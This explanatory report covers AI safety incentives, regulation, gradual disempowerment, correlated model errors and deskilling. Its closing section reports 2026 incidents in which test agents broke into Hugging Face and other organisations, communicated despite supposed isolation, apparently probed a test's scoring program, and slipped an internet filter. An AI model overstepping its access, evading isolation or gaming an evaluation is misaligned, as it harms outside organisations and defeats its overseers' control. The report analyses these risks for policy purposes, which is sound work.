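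In Laufer and colleagues' example, the companies negotiate their revenue shares after the regulator announces the rule, and the minimum of 0.49 still reduces safety to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also prove that some weak rule on the second company will reduce safety however the two split revenue, as long as each gets some. The proof covers the version of the model in which safety is the only quality and costs rise with the square of the improvement. Simulations that added performance as a second quality showed the same pattern.

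The last row of the table shows that with a minimum for each company, safety doubles and both earn more than with no rule. Without a rule, each company does too little because it pays the full cost of its improvements but gets only half the revenue from them. Both would gain from a promise to do more, but the second company would be tempted to break it once the developer had done its part. Regulation makes the promise credible, which might be one reason companies sometimes ask for it.

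The backfiring depends on whether the developer can push work onto the other company without losing it as a customer. A large bank, for example, could switch to a developer that tests its models properly. In the model, safety is also a single quantity that either company can supply. But an insurer can't easily repair an AI system that misreads photographs, and a developer can't give the insurer's claims handlers more time.

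The AI Act puts duties on both companies, in line with the model's recommendation, but many of these duties concern procedures and documents rather than a minimum level of safety. The model's warning therefore applies less to the Act than to a rule such as one that binds only the insurer and caps its error rate slightly above the current level.

### What changes when the price depends on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion using a newer model, in which one developer serves several competing companies. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting more training data, and then negotiates a fee with each company. The companies can make their own copies of the AI safer before they compete for customers. In the main version of the model, only the companies bear the losses when the AI causes an accident,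 through fines or damage to their reputation.

Each company invests until more safety would cost it more than it saves. The developer's investment counts towards that level, so a company does only what is left:

*company's investment = target − developer's contribution*, or zero if the developer has already reached the target

Suppose the target is 100 units and the developer contributes 40. (The units are invented.) The table shows how several rules would change this.

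| Rule | Developer contributes | Each company adds | Total safety investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Developer must contribute at least 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Developer must contribute at least 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Each company must reach at least 90 in total | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Each company must reach at least 130 in total | 40 | 90 | 130 |

A rule on the developer can therefore lead its customers to do less for safety, and a moderate rule doesn't increase total safety. But no minimum standard reduces total safety. In particular, the developer doesn't cut its own effort in response to a rule on its customers, whereas it does in Laufer and colleagues' model.

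Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler treatment of costs, bargaining and competition. The order of events probably matters too. In the earlier model, the companies agree how to share revenue before either invests, so a developer that invests less keeps the same share. In Tsoy's model, the fee comes after the developer invests, and customers pay less for a model that leaves them with more work. By this reasoning, a customer that signs a long contract at a fixed price is more exposed to a careless developer than one that can renegotiate after testing each new version.

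The developer may still invest too little, because it receives only part of what its customers gain. Suppose it charges a subscription, has the same bargaining power as each customer, and its data's usefulness to customers grows with the square root of the amount. It would collect only a quarter of the data that would maximise the joint profit of the developer and its customers, and would contribute 40 units of safety when 80 would be best. Total safety would be 100 either way, but each customer would have to add 60 units instead of 20, repeating work the developer could have done once for all of them. Tsoy suggests that subsidising the developer might help.

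Competition, by contrast, generally leads companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a company with a safer system has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. But competition can also make companies less careful, as in the race where two insurers skip their tests to launch first. Which effect is stronger depends on whether accidents cost a company more than a late launch does.

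Tsoy also considers a law that makes the developer share the liability. If the total liability stays the same and the companies can negotiate both the fee and the customers' safety work, the developer charges more to cover its new risk, and nobody invests more in safety. If that is right, a liability cap mostly changes the price of the agent.

Tsoy's result differs from the earlier example, in which the split of liability decided who took care, because Tsoy assumes the companies can bargain over the safety work itself. A contract can require a test on 300 claims and say who pays for it, but it can't easily specify how carefully a handler reads the forty-first refusal of the day. A small insurer that accepts a supplier's standard terms may be unable to bargain at all. The result is therefore most believable for large customers and for work that both sides can check.

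Increasing total liability affects safety in two opposing ways. Higher fines for accidents make safety investment more worthwhile, but they also make AI less profitable, which reduces what companies can gain from improving it. The first effect is stronger when better training would prevent most of the accidents. If many accidents would happen anyway, companies may respond mainly by using less AI.

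Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the companies are alike, that AI doesn't transform their industry and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. Its main measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers. In an extension that includes this harm, the best level of safety investment could be higher or lower, because safer AI is cheaper to use and companies then use it more. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies.

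In both models, companies care about safety only as far as it affects their revenue or costs. That is a serious limitation for the claims agent, because dividing liability between the insurer and its supplier does not help a claimant who never seeks compensation. A regulator that made insurers reopen similar claims after each successful appeal could make the insurer pay for more of the harm without anyone having to decide whether the AI model or the claims handler was to blame.

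## What many separate adoption decisions add up to

Nobody is responsible for the combined effect of most insurers, banks and public offices automating within the same few years, even though each insurer is responsible for its own claims agent. Each organization could decide sensibly and still contribute to an outcome none of them wanted. If shops all replace their staff, for example, each loses customers who worked at the others. Some researchers think people could lose their influence over companies and governments in a similar way, perhaps permanently.

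### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out this argument in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems can't work without human labour and thought.
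3. If AI takes over much of that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that grow rich from automation can use the money to shape the laws on automation, for example.
6. If people lose influence in all these areas together, they may be unable to command resources or affect decisions, or in the worst case to survive.

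The argument applies even if no AI system seeks power and every claims agent and benefits agent does exactly what the organisation running it wants.

In the economy, people matter as workers and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70%. Companies sell what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have it because someone needs their work. If AI did that work instead, the income would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it, and companies would have less reason to make things for ordinary households.

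States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and staff. Suppose a government raises most of its revenue from taxes on wages and employs a million people to run its offices. If it loses public support, a general strike could cut its revenue and close its offices within days. If it instead taxed a few AI companies and used AI agents for the office work, the same strike would have little effect on either. The government would then have less to fear from breaking election laws, even if the laws themselves hadn't changed.

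Companies might be unable to hold back from this even if their managers disliked where it led. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company that insists on close human oversight could lose business to one that doesn't, and they expect those who resist the pressure to be replaced by those who give in. In one outcome they describe, people stay prosperous through shares or government payments but have less and less say in decisions. In the other, people struggle to afford land, energy and food even though the economy is growing fast.

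The third step is the hardest to establish. Many governments that live on oil revenue need little from their citizens and are autocratic, which gives the step some support. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. Pensioners also fit the step poorly, since most neither work nor fight yet have a great deal of political influence. However, they vote alongside workers whom the state needs, and their position might be less secure if it needed nobody. These examples suggest that a state's dependence on people's labour helps to protect their rights, but that other things protect them too.

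The argument also assumes that AI will eventually do nearly all mental work better than people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### Earlier versions of the argument

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction and no single person, company or machine is the cause. He defined a "robust agent-agnostic process" as one that continues in much the same way no matter who carries out its parts. Competition between companies is an example, because if one insurer's chief executive refuses to automate, she may lose her job or her customers, and someone else automates instead. In one of the stories, automated companies trade with each other until they form a network that needs nothing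 from outside.

One objection is that a fully automated company could still serve its shareholders. If its AI did what they wanted, the company would be as efficient as its rivals, and it isn't clear when the shareholders would lose control of it. This is a good objection as far as shareholders are concerned, but it is less reassuring for people who own no shares and whose only economic power came from their work.

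Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, compared the process to evolution. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on that paper, calls an AI system's trait "selfish" if the trait expands AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. For instance, insurers will tend to keep a claims product longer if it is hard to disconnect from their records. After several rounds of replacing software, they could end up mostly with products they can't easily leave, although none of them asked for that.

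Critch and Hendrycks were mainly concerned with competition. Kulveit and colleagues also explain why institutions have looked after people until now, and therefore what might be lost.

### The case that organisations will stay in control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a very different view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings, jobs and training around them. AI has to go through similar stages, in which people develop a new method, turn it into a useful product, learn to work with it and change their organisations around it. A better model directly speeds up only the first of these stages.

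In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. An earlier review they co-wrote listed about 50 uses of software that helps make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. When hospitals used a more complex tool to predict sepsis, it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

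Narayanan and Kapoor accept that having a person approve every action usually fails, because the person stops paying attention or a less careful competitor wins. They propose measures between that and full trust in the model, including audits, alarms that call in a person when something unusual happens, limits on what a system can access, and actions that staff can reverse. They predict that people will spend a growing share of their work controlling AI and specifying what it should do. If they are right, companies and governments will still need people, and the third step of the disempowerment argument fails.

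Narayanan and Kapoor also think market forces will do much to keep AI under control, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo had the best safety record and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But unlike a car crash, which is public and usually costs the operator money, a wrongful refusal of benefits may stay private and cost the office little. They do say regulation has to fill such gaps, and that companies have often raced to cut safety costs until regulators made them pay for the harm. Their case for optimism therefore depends quite heavily on governments regulating well. Their analysis leaves out military AI.

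### Replies from both sides

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very quickly, replied that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, not cautious hospitals. It also cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. The group considers AI developers themselves, governments and armed forces the most important adopters.

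Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* responds that having access to a product is different from using it in ways that change how people work. A survey by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently measured different things, and neither measured how often doctors followed advice they would otherwise have rejected.

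Another reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, objects that slow early effects don't show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the dispute and calls the evidence mixed. People who expect rapid change can say that even electricity took decades to raise productivity, so a delay now proves little. They also think much more capable systems could remove the obstacles to their own adoption by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation.

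Slow adoption matters less to this dispute than it might appear, because the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also take decades. Slow adoption gives voters and regulators more time to respond, but they still have to notice the problem and agree on what to do. The deeper disagreement is about whether people will remain necessary and whether ordinary controls will still work once AI is far more capable.

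Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their argument in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Slow adoption delays the effects on jobs, but an attacker can use AI for hacking without waiting for any organisation to redesign its work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to spend more on defending targets such as schools, hospitals and power grids.

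### What adoption in 2026 suggests

Most of the 2026 figures seem to fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. About a quarter of American businesses used AI in the autumn, and most businesses that use it do so only to help people with their tasks. Fewer companies cut staff because of AI than had expected to. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) suggests some reasons, at least for charities and similar bodies. Eight of the 15 people interviewed described organisational inertia, including approval procedures that didn't suit the trial and error that AI projects need. Seven said their organisations lacked the skills or systems to use AI reliably.

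The exceptions fit the AI Futures Project's reply better. At the software company that set out to double its output, nearly a third of code changes ended up getting no human review, though management hadn't aimed for that. Software is probably the easiest office work to automate, so other industries may follow later or not at all. Large companies have also cut jobs at similar rates whether or not their AI had paid off, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers wait until a system is reliable.

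None of this tests the disempowerment argument directly, because an organisation can use AI everywhere and still depend on its staff. Better evidence would be a lasting fall in labour's share of income, a government that raised less and less of its revenue from taxes on wages and household spending, or laws that increasingly departed from what voters wanted, though each of these could also have other causes. For now, companies and governments still need people, so the argument is a forecast about much more capable AI rather than a description of 2026.

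### Many organisations, one model

Two smaller effects don't depend on forecasts about superhuman AI. One is that a single fault can affect many organisations at once, because they buy from the same few developers.

Suppose three home insurers each use AI to decide whom to insure, and each wrongly rejects 4% of suitable applicants. If 100,000 suitable people apply to all three, every insurer wrongly rejects 4,000 of them in either of the cases below. (The figures are invented.)

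| | Rejected at least once | Rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|
| The insurers' errors are unrelated | About 11,500 | About 6 |
| All three make the same errors | 4,000 | 4,000 |

If the insurers' errors are unrelated, almost everyone whom one insurer wrongly rejects can get cover from another, but if they all make the same errors, 4,000 people can't get cover anywhere. An insurer testing only its own system would find a 4% error rate either way, so it couldn't tell which case it was in. Real insurers' errors would partly overlap, because each insurer adds its own rules and data.

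Buying from different developers protects against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a test with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The study used test questions and a résumé-screening task, so it is good evidence that models share weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how many applicants organisations have wrongly rejected as a result.

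These results support Catalini and colleagues' warning about using one AI system to check another. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that agents that share a fault will all agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A handler who reviews only the claims on which two agents disagree would miss the mistakes they share.

Models can also fail at the same moment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The software wasn't a language model, but this happened because many organisations relied on one supplier and installed its update at the same time. When Anthropic halted access to one of its models in June 2026, customers who had done nothing wrong lost it too.

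Sharing a model has advantages. A developer can afford tests that no single insurer could pay for, and when it fixes a fault, every user benefits. Organisations may therefore have fewer but larger failures. An insurer can protect itself by keeping a second supplier or installing updates a week after its competitors do, but it has little reason to consider how much the whole industry depends on the same few suppliers. A financial supervisor is better placed to do that, and in the EU the Digital Operational Resilience Act lets supervisors oversee technology companies that many banks and insurers depend on.

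### Losing the ability to go back

Organisations may also lose the people who could take the work back. Suppose thirty insurers each replaced six of their eight claims handlers with the same agent. If one insurer had to switch the agent off, it would need six more handlers, and could probably find them among former staff, agencies and competitors. If a fault in the shared model forced all thirty to switch the agent off together, they would need 180 more, and only 60 would still be working in the industry. Each insurer could reasonably plan to hire temporary staff, but the plans couldn't all succeed at once.

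The shortage would get worse with time. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. A school-leaver who reads that claims handling has no future will train for something else. After ten years, an insurer that wanted to return to human decisions might find hardly anyone who knew how to judge a claim for a slow leak.

People who keep their jobs can lose skills too. The clearest measurement comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, which studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards.

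That is a fall of about a fifth within months. But the researchers didn't assign patients or doctors at random, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads might explain part of it. Only 19 doctors took part, and the AI recognised images rather than language. The study also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because the same doctors may have found more growths with the AI's help. Still, it suggests that experienced staff need to keep doing some of the work unaided if they are to remain a fallback.

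The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. It found no clear effect on the total number of jobs, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. If that demand stays weak, fewer experienced workers would be available later.

An insurer could preserve these skills by having its handlers decide one claim in ten without seeing the agent's proposal. But this would cost money every week, and much of the benefit would go to other insurers that could later hire those handlers. Most insurers will therefore probably do less of this than their industry needs.

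### Incidents at the developers

Developers' own systems have caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026, so all this attention to customers may seem misplaced. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. A week later, OpenAI found that its agents had likely carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

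METR, which evaluates AI models, separately investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India.

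No customer's procurement rules or human review could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't sold anyone the system that carried it out. The attack is therefore strong evidence that regulating only customers would leave a serious danger unaddressed. It also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. They could reply that OpenAI was in effect deploying the agents when it ran them with a route to the internet. But if that was deployment, the ordinary controls they recommend, such as isolation and limited access, failed at a company that understands these systems better than almost any customer does.

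The incident is much weaker evidence of how often customers' agents will misbehave, because OpenAI was testing hacking, which is very different from comparing plumbers' invoices, and customers usually get models with more safeguards. Customers are still responsible for the decisions that only they make. An insurer that connects an agent to its payment system without a spending limit has made a mistake similar to OpenAI's, and can correct it without the developer's help.

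Each side's share of responsibility also depends on the danger. The developer has the most control over whether an agent breaks into other companies' computers, because it can train, test and securely isolate the agent. For a gradual loss of human influence, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. For example, a developer could train a perfectly obedient model and still have no say in whether thirty insurers use it to replace their claims handlers.

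The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February before these incidents, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The July attack doesn't contradict this, because OpenAI was able to contain its agents once it had identified them. But according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly has warned that preventing a critical incident today gives no assurance of control over more capable systems. The paper itself argues that people and institutions give control away rather than have it taken from them. That describes an insurer that stops reading refusals much better than it describes the July attack, since OpenAI didn't choose to give up control of 1,200 agents.
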